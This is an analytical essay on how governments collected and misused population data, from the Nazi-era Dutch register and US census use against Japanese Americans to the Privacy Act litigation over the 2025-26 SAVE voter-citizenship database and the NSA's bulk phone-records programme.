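Griffioen and Zeller find that other causes mattered more. The German police had almost sole control of the deportations from the Netherlands and used deception to keep people from hiding. For example, they issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and then withdrew them one by one. In Belgium, the German police carried out violent raids from the start, which drove the remaining Jews into hiding. France's Vichy government helped with mass arrests at first but refused to continue from October 1942, largely because the churches protested. Dutch networks for hiding people developed only after the strikes of April and May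 1943, when most Dutch Jews had already been deported.

Croes and Peter Tammes tested such explanations inside the Netherlands. They compared the wartime lists with a memorial book of the dead and calculated survival rates for 306 municipalities. In Enschede 52% of Jews survived, compared with 19% in Winterswijk, also in the east, and 25% in Amsterdam. Officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere, so registration can't explain these differences. Croes concludes that it can't explain the low national rate either.

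That second conclusion does not follow. Because the register was the same in every town, it cannot explain why survival differed between towns, but it may still have lowered survival in all of them. To measure its effect, researchers would need comparable Dutch towns without the register, and there were none.

Croes suspects that the hunt for people in hiding mattered more. He estimates that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of some 28,000 Jews in hiding in the Netherlands, but at most 8,240 in Belgium, where about as many hid. Griffioen and Zeller think the Dutch figure is too high because it includes people punished for other offences. Even on Croes's figure, the hunt explains only part of the gap in survival rates between the two countries. If none of the 12,000 had been caught, about 48,000 of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands (34%) would have survived, still far below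 Belgium's 62%.

The bigger difference is that only about a fifth of the Jews in the Netherlands went into hiding, compared with roughly two fifths in Belgium. The identity card probably discouraged some from hiding, but so did German deception and the lack of people who would shelter them. A less efficient register did not guarantee safety either, since only 35% of the Jews of Antwerp survived. The Dutch register most likely made the persecution quicker and more thorough, but nobody has shown how many deaths it caused.

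### Attacks on the records

The Dutch resistance forged many identity cards, and one group made about 80,000 forged documents. But officials could expose a forged card by checking it against the registry. On 27 March 1943 resistance members bombed the Amsterdam civil registry to prevent such checks. They destroyed only part of the records, and the Germans executed twelve people for the attack. The bombing probably saved lives, but it came eight months after the deportations began and did not affect the card indexes held by the inspectorate and the German police. British aircraft bombed the inspectorate's building in The Hague in April 1944, after most of the deportations were over.

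Copies also make it hard to undo data collection in peacetime. In April 1946 the Dutch government told municipalities to send in the population cards marked "J" so that it could destroy them. But many municipalities had kept copies of the lists they had made for the German police, and Croes and Tammes used these copies sixty years later. Enforcing a late limit on data requires finding every copy, whereas the break-up of AT&T dealt with offices and cables that each existed in one place.

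### The American census and Japanese Americans

American census officials promised confidentiality long before they had a law to support it. In 1910, President Taft proclaimed that the census had nothing to do with army service and that answering it could harm no one. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) recounts that during the First World War the government used the 1910 answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. Officials argued that Taft's proclamation did not have the force of law. In 1929, Congress passed a law that restricted census answers to statistical purposes and forbade anyone to use them to the detriment of the person concerned.

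The Census Bureau kept to this use limit at first, repeatedly refusing to give the FBI information on people under investigation, including a Japanese American. In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed changing the law, and the bureau's director, William Austin, helped stop them. He had to retire in early 1941. His successor, J. C. Capt, began working to lift the restriction within days of his appointment, according to Anderson and Seltzer in *Discussion*.

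In November 1941, a presidential adviser also asked for census figures on everyone of Japanese descent, down to the county level, in a memo quoted in *Before Pearl Harbor* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2023). The bureau published its first tables on this group two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December. In January 1942 it gave the military figures by census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood, and later it supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. It also sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help the army plan. The army removed about 120,000 people from the West Coast, most of them American citizens.

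The tables and maps contained no names, so they did not clearly break the 1929 law. But if soldiers know that forty Japanese Americans live on a certain block, they can find them by knocking on doors. Seltzer and Anderson call such figures "mesodata", statistics for areas small enough to guide an operation on the ground. The army had other ways to find people, but the War Department's own report, quoted in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, called the 1940 census the "most important single source of information" before the removal.

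Meanwhile, Capt also kept trying to release individual records. A bill he supported passed the Senate in 1941 but stalled in the House. After Pearl Harbor he asked for an executive order but did not get one, and the budget director refused to put the change into the administration's war powers bill. In February 1942 Capt arranged for an amendment to reach the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. It became part of the Second War Powers Act, passed in March, which let the Commerce Department give individual census answers to other agencies for use in the war.

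Charles Louis Kincannon, a former director of the bureau, objected to Anderson and Seltzer's view of its wartime leaders. In *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* (2009), he accuses them of treating a disorganised archive as a sign of conspiracy. That may be fair where records are missing, but Capt's campaign is well documented. In January 1942, before the law changed, Capt told the bureau's advisory committee that if the defence authorities wanted names, he would give them "further means of checking individuals".

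The bureau long denied releasing any names, and in 2001 Seltzer and Anderson had no proof that it had. In 2007 they found some in Commerce Department records. In August 1943, while investigating a threat to President Roosevelt, the Secret Service asked for a list of Japanese Americans in the Washington area, and the bureau supplied it within seven days. The list had 79 names according to The Daily Herald and 76 according to The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say*. The release was legal under the 1942 Act, as Fordham University notes in its account of the research.

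Seltzer thought that such a quick answer pointed to a routine procedure, but the records he and Anderson found do not show similar releases for other parts of the country. The National Archives' *Asian American and Pacific Islander Records* says that individual census data aided the removal itself, whereas Seltzer and Anderson documented only tables, maps and expert help for the West Coast.

The wartime provision expired in 1947, and in 1976 Congress removed most of the remaining authority to release individual answers, according to *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (Anderson, 2022). Other agencies could still get small-area tables, and in 2003 the Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans by postal code.

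### The German census judgment of 1983

The Nazis had also used the German censuses of 1933 and 1939 against Jews. *Rhythm and Vigilance*, a study of German privacy campaigners, finds that the memory of those censuses still underlies much of their suspicion of mass data collection. That suspicion was strong when West Germany planned a census for April 1983. The law required everyone to answer and allowed municipalities to use the answers to correct their population registers. Many people threatened to boycott the census. The Federal Constitutional Court stopped it two weeks before it was due to start and gave its judgment in December.

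The court based its argument mainly on the ability of computers to store unlimited amounts of data about a person, retrieve it in seconds and combine it with other collections into a fairly complete profile, which the person could not check. People who do not know what others know about them may try not to attract attention. For example, someone who expects the authorities to record attendance at a political meeting may stay at home. The court considered this a harm to democracy as well as to the individual. The harm occurs even if no official misuses the data, so the argument is close to the republican idea of domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will.

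The court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of human dignity and the free development of personality. This right lets people decide, in principle, when to disclose personal data and how others may use it. The state can restrict it only for an overriding public interest, through a clear and proportionate law. The court also held that no piece of data is trivial once computers can process it, because its importance depends on what it is combined with. Legislators must therefore state precisely why they are making people provide personal data, and officials may not stockpile it for undecided purposes.

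The court accepted that nobody can list in advance every question a census will help to answer, but in return it required strict secrecy, early removal of names and a clear separation between statistics and administration. It upheld most of the census law and struck down the rules on correcting the registers and passing identifiable data to other authorities. West Germany held the census in 1987 under a revised law.

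The judgment gave constitutional force to purpose limitation, the rule that whoever collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. American officials had proposed a similar rule in 1973, and the Council of Europe had included purpose limitation in a data protection convention in 1981. The European Union adopted it in 1995 and kept it in its current data protection law.

Purpose limitation restricts how data is used, and it would not have stopped Seyss-Inquart, who did not answer to Dutch courts. The confidentiality of American census data was also a limit on use, and Congress suspended it less than four months after Pearl Harbor. The ban on stockpiling data is more useful against a change of regime, because it leaves the next government with less data.

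### Whether to collect the data at all

Seltzer and Anderson write that the ultimate safeguard is not to gather or keep data that links a person to a vulnerable group. A later Dutch government removed religion from the population register, and a 1978 French law restricts computer records of racial origins, religion and political opinions.

Rwanda provides the strongest support for this approach. In the 1930s the Belgian colonial administration used a population register to fix who was Hutu and who was Tutsi, so that it could favour the Tutsi. The Belgians switched their support to the Hutu in 1959, and the register continued after independence. In 1994 the organisers of the genocide used information from it to plan the killing of Tutsi. A group that benefits from a classification at first may therefore suffer from it later.

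Leaving data out has two problems. Persecutors do not always choose their victims by religion or ethnicity, and some have targeted city dwellers or educated people, whom many ordinary records would identify. The missing data may also have been useful to the people it describes. In the United States and Britain, some minority groups have been among the strongest supporters of detailed ethnicity questions, because governments need the answers to correct past discrimination.

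A sample survey can meet much of this need, since it can show that a minority is poorer or less healthy while listing only a small part of its members. Other benefits require records on everyone. A health service needs names and addresses to invite every child for vaccination, and a pension office needs to know who has reached retirement age or died. Medical researchers also use complete registers to study rare conditions. In a study published in 2002, Danish epidemiologists led by Kreesten Madsen used the personal number in the national register to link vaccination and psychiatric records for everyone born in Denmark from 1991 to 1998, more than half a million children. They found no more autism among children vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella than among the others.

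These uses justify keeping a register, but none requires it to include religion, so it is better to decide on each item separately than to accept or reject the whole register. Still, leaving religion out would have only partly protected Dutch Jews. The Germans would have lost a way to check who had failed to register, but almost everyone registered when ordered to.

Storing a population register in many places is not enough to prevent its misuse. The Netherlands now deliberately keeps its register decentralised, which makes it harder for one office to misuse. But municipalities also held the registers in 1941, and the German police got their lists by asking each one.

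## The US Privacy Act, from the 1965 data centre to the 2026 voter database

The United States has no national population register like the Dutch one. Its agencies hold records on nearly everyone, but each keeps its own, and since the 1960s Congress has tried to stop officials from combining them. The main law is the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed early, while most government files were still separate. Its hardest test came in 2025, when the federal government connected Social Security records to an immigration database so that states could check whether their voters were citizens.

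### The plan for a national data centre

In April 1965 a committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles proposed a federal data centre. The Social Science Research Council, which supports academic research, had asked the committee to examine how the government preserved economic data. The Ruggles Report inventoried the files of 20 agencies, which held about 600 major bodies of data on some 100 million punched cards and 30,000 magnetic tapes.

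Researchers could use very little of this. Agencies published summary tables and often neglected or threw away the individual records behind them. Tables had been enough when people did the arithmetic by hand, but by 1965 universities had computers that could analyse the records themselves. For instance, a researcher who wants to know how much schooling raises income needs both facts about the same people, and can't get them from one table of incomes and another of school attendance.

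The Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, asked the economist Edgar Dunn to review the proposal. In a report later that year, Dunn argued that putting the tapes in one building would achieve little. Agencies had used different definitions and categories, so nobody could combine their records on the same person or firm. He wanted a centre that would set common standards and link the records.

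To link the agencies' records, the centre had to keep something that identified each person. The economist Carl Kaysen, who led a further review, told a Senate subcommittee in 1967 that the centre would bring their data "into a single consistent body" and would probably identify people by Social Security number. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan (2026) quotes this testimony in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, the ruling on the voter database.

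The planners wanted what Dunn called a statistical system, which studies groups, rather than an intelligence system, which gathers information about particular people. But the police could use the same tape that matched someone's tax and census records for an economist. Only rules about use would prevent a statistical system from serving as an intelligence system, and Ruggles and Dunn had given those rules little attention.

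In July 1966 Cornelius Gallagher, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, held hearings on the plan before a House subcommittee on the invasion of privacy. Witnesses such as the journalist Vance Packard and the law professor Charles Reich feared that a mistake or an old misdeed would follow people for life, in a file they could not see or respond to. Paul Baran, an engineer who had helped invent the technique behind computer networks, pointed out that separate computers connected by telephone lines could pose the same danger as a single centre.

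The outcry ended the plan. Its supporters had not worked out safeguards, and the centre would have mainly benefited a small number of researchers while holding records on nearly every voter. It was also easy to stop because it did not exist yet, so it had no staff, contractors or users to defend it. In 1968 the House committee advised against any such centre until its planners could guarantee privacy, and Congress never funded one. This was a loss for researchers, though the Census Bureau met part of their need by releasing samples of individual answers without names.

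### How the Privacy Act works

After the data centre was stopped, agencies still moved their own files onto computers. Congress passed the Privacy Act at the end of 1974, a few months after the Watergate scandal forced President Nixon to resign. Its supporters wanted to make it legally impossible for the government to assemble "anything resembling a '1984' personal dossier on a citizen". The Act regulates how agencies keep and share records rather than simply banning large databases. It is therefore mostly a limit on use, although its supporters were worried about the government's capacity to assemble such dossiers.

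The Act covers any "system of records", a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. An agency that creates or changes such a system must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must state whom the system covers, what it contains, where the information comes from, who may use it and how people can see and contest their records. The public must have 30 days to comment before a new use begins. The agency must also keep its records accurate enough to be fair to the people in them.

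An agency may not disclose someone's record, even to another agency, without that person's written consent unless one of about a dozen exceptions applies. The most flexible exception allows disclosure for a "routine use", which the Act defines as one "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". This is a form of purpose limitation, but the agency writes its own list of routine uses, and judges disagree about what "compatible" means. Judge Gregory Katsas described the disagreement in his dissent in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Some courts require "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the old purpose and the new. Two judges in a 1993 case thought a new use was compatible if it did not conflict with the old one or frustrate it. Few uses would fail that test. Showing a pension record to the police, for example,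 does not interfere with paying the pension.

Agencies soon relied on this exception to compare whole files. In 1977 the federal welfare department began matching welfare rolls against the government's payroll to find employees claiming benefits improperly. Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. An agency now needs a written agreement before it shares records for a matching programme, and it generally has to verify a match and let the person respond before it cuts off a benefit. Congress wrote these rules mainly for federal benefits and payrolls, so it is unclear how far they protect voters.

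The 1988 law also states that nothing in it authorises a "national data bank" or the direct linking of agencies' computer systems. This provision does not prohibit such links, so another statute can still authorise them.

The Act's remedies are fairly weak. People can sue to see or correct their records. They can claim damages only if an agency broke the Act intentionally or wilfully, and since a 2012 Supreme Court decision they have also had to prove a financial loss. An official who knowingly makes a forbidden disclosure commits a minor offence and can be fined up to $5,000. The Act does not expressly let a court order an agency to stop sharing data, so challengers also rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions.

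An early Senate bill would have created an independent privacy board and extended the rules to private organisations, but Congress dropped both measures. The Act therefore applies to companies only when they run a system of records for a federal agency. A company can assemble the sort of file that Gallagher's witnesses feared without breaking the Act.

### Linking the files in 2025

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos". It required agency heads to give designated federal officials access to all unclassified records, as far as the law allowed, so that they could look for waste and fraud. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office Trump had created in January, was already seeking data from the Social Security Administration.

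Trade unions and a pensioners' group sued to block DOGE's access to data. The Jackpot's *DOGE Wins at Supreme Court; Conservative Majority Ends Limits on Data Access* reports that Judge Ellen Hollander restricted that access, finding that the plaintiffs would probably win under the Privacy Act. She called DOGE's search for fraud "a fishing expedition" based on little more than suspicion. An appeals court voted nine to six to keep the restrictions, but the Supreme Court suspended them in June 2025.

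A second executive order, on elections, was issued on 25 March. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to give state and local officials free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship, and the Social Security Administration to open its databases to the same officials. Homeland Security already ran a suitable system, Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE). Congress had ordered it created in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of benefit applicants, and states had used it to check some voters since 2005. Homeland Security changed SAVE in several ways in May 2025.

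| | SAVE before May 2025 | SAVE after May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | Homeland Security, State Department and Justice Department | Social Security master file as well |
| People covered | Mainly immigrants and naturalised citizens | Citizens by birth as well |
| How users look someone up | By immigration number | By full or partial Social Security number as well |
| Size of a search | One person at a time | Whole lists |

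The two agencies signed their agreement on 15 May and opened the new system on 22 May, less than two months after the executive order. They could move this fast because most of the work was already done. Nearly every American had a Social Security number, and since 1972 Congress had required the Social Security Administration to ask applicants for evidence of their citizenship. Only the law kept the files apart, so agencies willing to risk a lawsuit could join them quickly. Joining them did not require a central building, as Baran had foreseen.

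To check its voters, a state fills in a spreadsheet with their names, dates of birth and either their full Social Security numbers or the last four digits. SAVE sends the list to the Social Security Administration, which compares it with the master file. The agency then tells Homeland Security whether each person's details match, what citizenship status the file shows and whether the person has died. If the state gave only the last four digits, Homeland Security also receives the full number.

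If the Social Security file shows that someone is a citizen, SAVE reports this to the state, which has nothing more to do. If it doesn't, SAVE needs an immigration number from the state or the file to search 16 more federal systems and possibly refer the case to an analyst. Without that number, SAVE requests more information from the state. If the state still can't get confirmation, it must ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

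The new system spread quickly. Katsas reports that 27 states use SAVE to check voters and made some 60 million voter queries between January 2025 and April 2026. SAVE queries for all purposes, including driving licences and welfare benefits, rose from about 25 million in the 2024 fiscal year to 200 million in 2025.

### Citizens whom the system could not confirm

The master file is often out of date on citizenship because the Social Security Administration never needed it to be current. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and they do not have to report the change until they ask for a new card or claim a benefit. Until then, the file may still list them as non-citizens. The errors mostly affect naturalised citizens, who have the same right to vote as other citizens.

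In internal documents from July and September 2025, Homeland Security officials warned that "[s]hortfalls in data accuracy" could produce "incomplete or false results". The Social Security Administration cautioned that its citizenship data was accurate for its own programmes but might not be current for other purposes.

The first reported cases came from Texas, where SAVE failed to confirm the citizenship of several members of the League of Women Voters, a group that registers voters. Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Use Beefed-Up Citizenship Verification System* (2026) reports that the state cancelled one newly naturalised citizen's registration without her knowledge, while two others had to prove their citizenship to stay on the rolls. A League member in Virginia had noticed the risk and tried unsuccessfully to correct the Social Security record before the November 2025 elections.

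These cases show that the errors happen, but not how often. Even a low error rate would affect many people. If, hypothetically, SAVE wrongly failed to confirm one citizen in every thousand queries, 60 million queries would produce 60,000 errors. Most of those people could probably find a passport or a naturalisation certificate, but the election office's letter may go to an old address, and some would learn of the problem only when they tried to vote.

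The government argues that SAVE does not remove anyone from the rolls. Solicitor General D. John Sauer (2026), in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, argues that SAVE never labels a person a noncitizen and only reports whether the federal government can confirm citizenship. On his account, the states decide whom to remove, so any harm to a voter comes from them. This describes the design fairly, but the D.C. Circuit replied that states run these checks because they expect to act on the results. It held that the federal government could foresee what Texas would do with an unconfirmed name.

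### The lawsuit and the ruling of June 2026

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. At the first hearing, the government would not say whether the Privacy Act applied to the changes, although it had published Privacy Act notices for SAVE and its predecessor since 2001. It conceded that if the Act applied, changes this large required a notice.

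After the hearing, Homeland Security published its notice on 31 October and the Social Security Administration published its own on 12 November. The system had been running for five months by then. The agencies invited comments but put the modified system into effect immediately, and they let the new routine uses begin after 30 days regardless of the comments.

On 17 November, in a first opinion in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, Sooknanan (2025) refused to suspend the system during the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm. States then ran their voter rolls through SAVE, and the Texas cases provided the missing evidence. After considering the full case, the same judge ruled on 22 June 2026 that the overhaul was unlawful.

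The ruling had three main grounds. The agencies had broken a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act. They had broken the Privacy Act by disclosing records without consent and by failing to give proper notice and a chance to comment. They had also acted arbitrarily, which the Administrative Procedure Act forbids. Homeland Security's internal documents described the changes as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. These grounds were enough to set the system aside, so Sooknanan did not decide whether it also broke the Privacy Act's accuracy rule or the matching rules of 1988. Those are the parts of the law closest to the voters' complaint, and they remain untested in this case.

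The government switched off the new features at once, but doing so conflicted with an earlier settlement. Florida and three other states had sued Homeland Security because the old SAVE couldn't answer most of their queries. In November 2025, two months after the League sued, the department settled by agreeing to keep bulk searches and searches by Social Security number. On 7 July 2026 a federal court in Florida enforced that settlement, and the government restored the features for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio only. The next day, Sooknanan refused to suspend the June ruling during the appeal (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2026).

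### The appeals court and the Supreme Court

The government relies mainly on a 1996 immigration law. One provision, section 1373, requires Homeland Security to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship or immigration status. The section also bars agencies and officials from restricting the exchange of such information with the department, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. Sauer argues that a duty to answer must include the power to check the records that contain the answer, and that "notwithstanding" overrides any conflicting restrictions in the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act.

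Sauer argues that the plaintiffs should lose even without that law. He says the Privacy Act expressly limits when a court may give orders about future conduct, and plaintiffs should not use the Administrative Procedure Act to get around those limits. He also says the agencies have now published their notices. He adds that the old system was slow and unreliable, while the new one handled more than a million requests a day and helped states keep ineligible people off voter rolls and federal benefits.

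On 4 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend the ruling. It considered only the Social Security Act, which protects Social Security numbers and related records held under any law passed since October 1990. The government argued that the agency has issued these numbers since the 1930s, so an older law governs them. But it had not raised this argument before the June ruling, and the majority declined to excuse the delay. The judges also doubted the argument, because the agency keeps adding to its records under newer laws, and a SAVE search creates new ones.

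Katsas, dissenting, gave a good historical reason for siding with the government on this point. Congress adopted the confidentiality rule together with provisions that newly allowed other agencies, such as the Department of Agriculture, to collect Social Security numbers, so it may never have meant the rule to cover the Social Security Administration's own core records.

On the Privacy Act, Katsas thought checking voters was compatible with the records' original purpose, since both involve establishing what a person is eligible for. If purposes are described that broadly, nearly any government file is compatible with any other. Katsas also thought the late notices had cured the earlier failure to publish any, because the Act requires an opportunity to comment but does not require officials to consider the comments.

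The majority's best argument comes from the 1996 law that contains Section 1373. That law also set up a system for checking whether employees may work, and it expressly allowed the Social Security Administration to match names and numbers for that purpose. It specified what the agency could report and restricted how others could use the answer. Section 1373 has no such provisions. It would be odd for Congress to permit matching so carefully in one part of a law and far more of it in another without mentioning Social Security.

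The Supreme Court suspended the June ruling on 25 September in an unsigned opinion, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority accepted that at least one plaintiff had a member who probably had the right to sue. She was a naturalised citizen in Louisiana whose Social Security record was out of date, and the state would probably have asked her for proof of citizenship. But the majority thought the claims would probably fail because section 1373 "likely supersedes restrictions on disclosure elsewhere". It reasoned that officials could not otherwise obey the section without breaking the privacy laws, and that Congress was unlikely to have put them in that position. It also held that the government would suffer irreparable harm if it could not use the system it considered best for answering the states.

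Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan. In the passage the majority quotes, she argues that section 1373 stops officials and agencies from restricting the exchange of information but leaves in place restrictions that Congress itself has written into law. On this reading, officials face no conflict because the section never requires them to break a statute. The majority called the distinction "illusory" because a law has no effect until some official invokes it. That reasoning would let the section override every confidentiality law that might protect information about someone's citizenship.

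Jackson also objected that the majority, in weighing the harms, "only looks at one side of the scale", as Stella quotes her in *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*. The immediate danger was smaller because federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election. Jackson therefore expected states to use the system for individual cases at most before the November 2026 midterms.

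According to the Supreme Court's docket, the order lasts until the appeal ends and the justices have dealt with any request to hear the case. It is not a final decision on the law.

### The Act's effect on the database

When Congress wrote the Privacy Act, it could foresee the harm, so it escaped the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. Kaysen had described linking agencies' files by Social Security number in 1967, and Congress wrote the law with that danger in mind. What happened in 2025 is close to what the law's supporters had feared. If the law proves too weak to stop it, the reason will be that Congress judged the threat correctly but designed the constraint poorly.

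The Act did give the plaintiffs grounds to sue. Their lawsuit led the agencies to publish the notices they had left out, and it brought the "not in compliance" documents into open court. The public learned what data SAVE collected, where the data went and what SAVE's own operators thought of the accuracy. Without such a law, the public might have learned much less and much later.

The Act was too slow to do more. The new SAVE ran for thirteen months before the June ruling and was back three months after it. The requirement to give notice before changing a system should have prevented this by letting critics sue before any state used the new features. But an agency that skips the notice loses little, because damages are hard to win and, if Katsas is right, the agency can publish the notice later and carry on.

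Meanwhile, the system was becoming entrenched. By the time of the ruling, 27 states were using SAVE to check voters, and four of them had a settlement that a court could enforce. This let the government describe the ruling as a "sudden upending" of an established service, although the service was only a year old. The D.C. Circuit countered that states had maintained their voter rolls for decades without the new features and could do so again during an appeal. The test for emergency orders favoured the system both in November 2025, when the plaintiffs could not yet prove the harm it would do, and in September 2026, when the harm of switching it off counted for more.

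Any later statute can also undo a limit that exists only in statute. If the Supreme Court's view holds, Congress removed the ban on sharing Social Security records for state voter checks through one general clause in a 1996 immigration law. Congress never debated lifting the ban, and nobody used the clause for this purpose for 29 years. Congress removed census confidentiality more openly in 1942, when it voted on an amendment about census records.

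States have a legitimate reason to want such checks, since federal law requires them to keep accurate voter rolls and non-citizens may not vote in federal elections. Congress could meet that need more carefully by following the model of the employment system it created in 1996. It could expressly authorise the matching of voter records, limit what the agencies report and how states use the answers, and require a second check before a state cancels anyone's registration.

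Even a final victory for the plaintiffs would not fully restore the earlier separation of the files. Homeland Security keeps a record for ten years on each person checked, and states can download the results for everyone on their lists.

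## The NSA's bulk collection of phone records

The League of Women Voters could sue over the voter database within four months because it knew the database existed. Few people could confirm that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls since 2001. From 2006 the agency relied on a law that let the government demand only records "relevant" to an investigation. A court that met in secret interpreted "relevant" to cover records of nearly every call in the country. Anyone could read that limit in the law, but until a leak in 2013 the public could not have known how little it restricted the agency.

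### The Church Committee and a new court

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, investigated the American intelligence agencies. It found that telegraph companies had been giving the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams since 1945. The NSA had also searched its intercepts for the names of particular Americans, including opponents of the Vietnam War. In a television interview in August 1975, Church warned that a government could turn the agency's equipment on Americans at any time and leave them no privacy. To keep the country from ever crossing "the abyss from which there is no return", he wanted the NSA to operate within the law and under proper supervision.

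Church worried about what the equipment could do, but Congress restricted how the government used it, much as it had with files in the Privacy Act. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 required a court order for wiretaps on suspected spies inside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that officials generally must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Congress created a special court to hear these requests. Its judges normally hear only the government's side, and its orders are classified.

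Secrecy of this kind is reasonable when a judge decides whether to allow a wiretap on one suspected spy. Ordinary judges also hear only the police when they issue a search warrant. Secrecy is much less suitable for deciding what a law means, because nobody argues for the other reading and nobody outside the court can criticise the result.

### Phone records and contact chaining

The NSA's programme collected the metadata of phone calls, meaning the two numbers, the time and the duration, but not what anyone said. Metadata can still be revealing. For example, calls to a cancer clinic, then three relatives, then a lawyer who writes wills suggest that the caller may be seriously ill.

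Analysts used the records for contact chaining, which starts from a suspect's number, called the seed. They looked up every number in contact with the seed, then every number in contact with those, and repeated the step once more. If each person has 40 contacts, the first step reaches 40 people, the second 40 × 40 = 1,600 and the third 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000. These are upper limits, since people who know each other share many contacts.

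The total depends heavily on how many contacts each person has. The government's privacy watchdog assumed 75, in a passage quoted in emptywheel's *PCLOB Estimates 120 Million Phone Numbers in Corporate Store* (2014).

| Steps from the seed | 40 contacts each | 75 contacts each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 75 |
| Two | 1,600 | 5,625 |
| Three | 64,000 | 421,875 |

In 2012 the NSA searched from fewer than 300 seed numbers, a figure officials often cited. But if each number had 75 contacts, 300 seeds could bring in records involving more than 120 million numbers. The results went into a separate database, the "corporate store", which analysts could search without showing suspicion again.

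### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215 let the FBI ask the FISA court for "any tangible things", including business records, for a terrorism investigation. In March 2006 Congress tried to tighten the section by requiring reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an authorised investigation. Two months later the court accepted that nearly all call records met this test. The NSA had been running its programme on the president's authority alone, and now it had a court order. Telephone companies had to hand over their records daily, and the court renewed its orders about every 90 days.

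The government argued that terrorists' calls were somewhere in the records and that analysts could find them only by searching the whole collection, so the whole collection was relevant. By the end of 2013, fifteen judges had approved the programme in 36 decisions. The court did not fully explain its reading of the law in writing until August 2013, after the leak.

The court limited how the NSA could use the records. Analysts could search them only for counterterrorism, and only starting from a number they had reasonable grounds to link to a terrorist group. But in January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been checking each day's new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. For several months afterward, the court made the agency seek approval for individual searches. So the judges were willing to discipline the NSA, but they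 depended on the government to report its own violations, and the government took almost three years to report these.

Some members of Congress knew about the programme. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, could not disclose classified information, so in May 2011 he warned only that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government interpreted the Patriot Act. *On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014) notes that journalists had reported bulk collection and people had sued over it well before 2013. But the public lacked official confirmation and the legal theory behind the programme, and without these a lawsuit had little chance.

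On 5 June 2013, *The Guardian* published the first of its articles based on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The government soon confirmed that the programme existed.

### What the programme had contributed

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan agency set up to check counterterrorism powers, should have examined the programme earlier, but all its seats were empty from January 2008 to August 2012, and its chairman took office only a week before the leak. The board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) drew on classified court opinions, briefings and a demonstration at the NSA.

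The board found no threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without the programme.

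Three of the five members concluded that the programme was illegal and should end. The records had no link to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and the majority thought that calling all of them relevant made the word meaningless. They also found that Section 215 did not allow orders for records that did not exist yet, and that it named the FBI, not the NSA, as the recipient.

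The government had also argued that Congress approved the secret interpretation of Section 215 when it renewed the law in 2010 and 2011. Courts sometimes assume that legislators who re-enact a law accept how judges have interpreted it. The board replied that applying this rule to a secret interpretation would "undermine the public's ability to know what the law is" (quoted in Techdirt, 2014).

### The case for the programme

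Officials defended the programme mainly as a way to search quickly across all telephone companies. Before the September 2001 attacks, the NSA intercepted calls from one of the hijackers to a safe house in Yemen without realising that he was in San Diego. A complete set of call records might have shown where he was. After an attack abroad, the records could also reassure investigators that the plotters had no contacts in the United States. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, the two dissenting board members, thought the majority gave too little weight to these benefits.

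This argument is hard to refute, because a tool meant for rare disasters may go years without preventing one. But the hijacker's case does not clearly show a need to collect everyone's records. The NSA already knew the number in Yemen, so the government could have asked the phone companies which American numbers were calling it.

Several judges found the programme constitutional, relying on *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 case in which police without a warrant had recorded the numbers a robbery suspect dialled. The Supreme Court held that callers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in numbers they give to the telephone company. Judge Claire Eagan of the FISA court reasoned in August 2013 that if one customer has no such right, neither do a million. That December, Judge William Pauley in New York upheld the programme and accepted that it worked only because it collected everything. Brett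 Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote in 2015 that even if the collection counted as a search, the need to prevent terrorism justified it.

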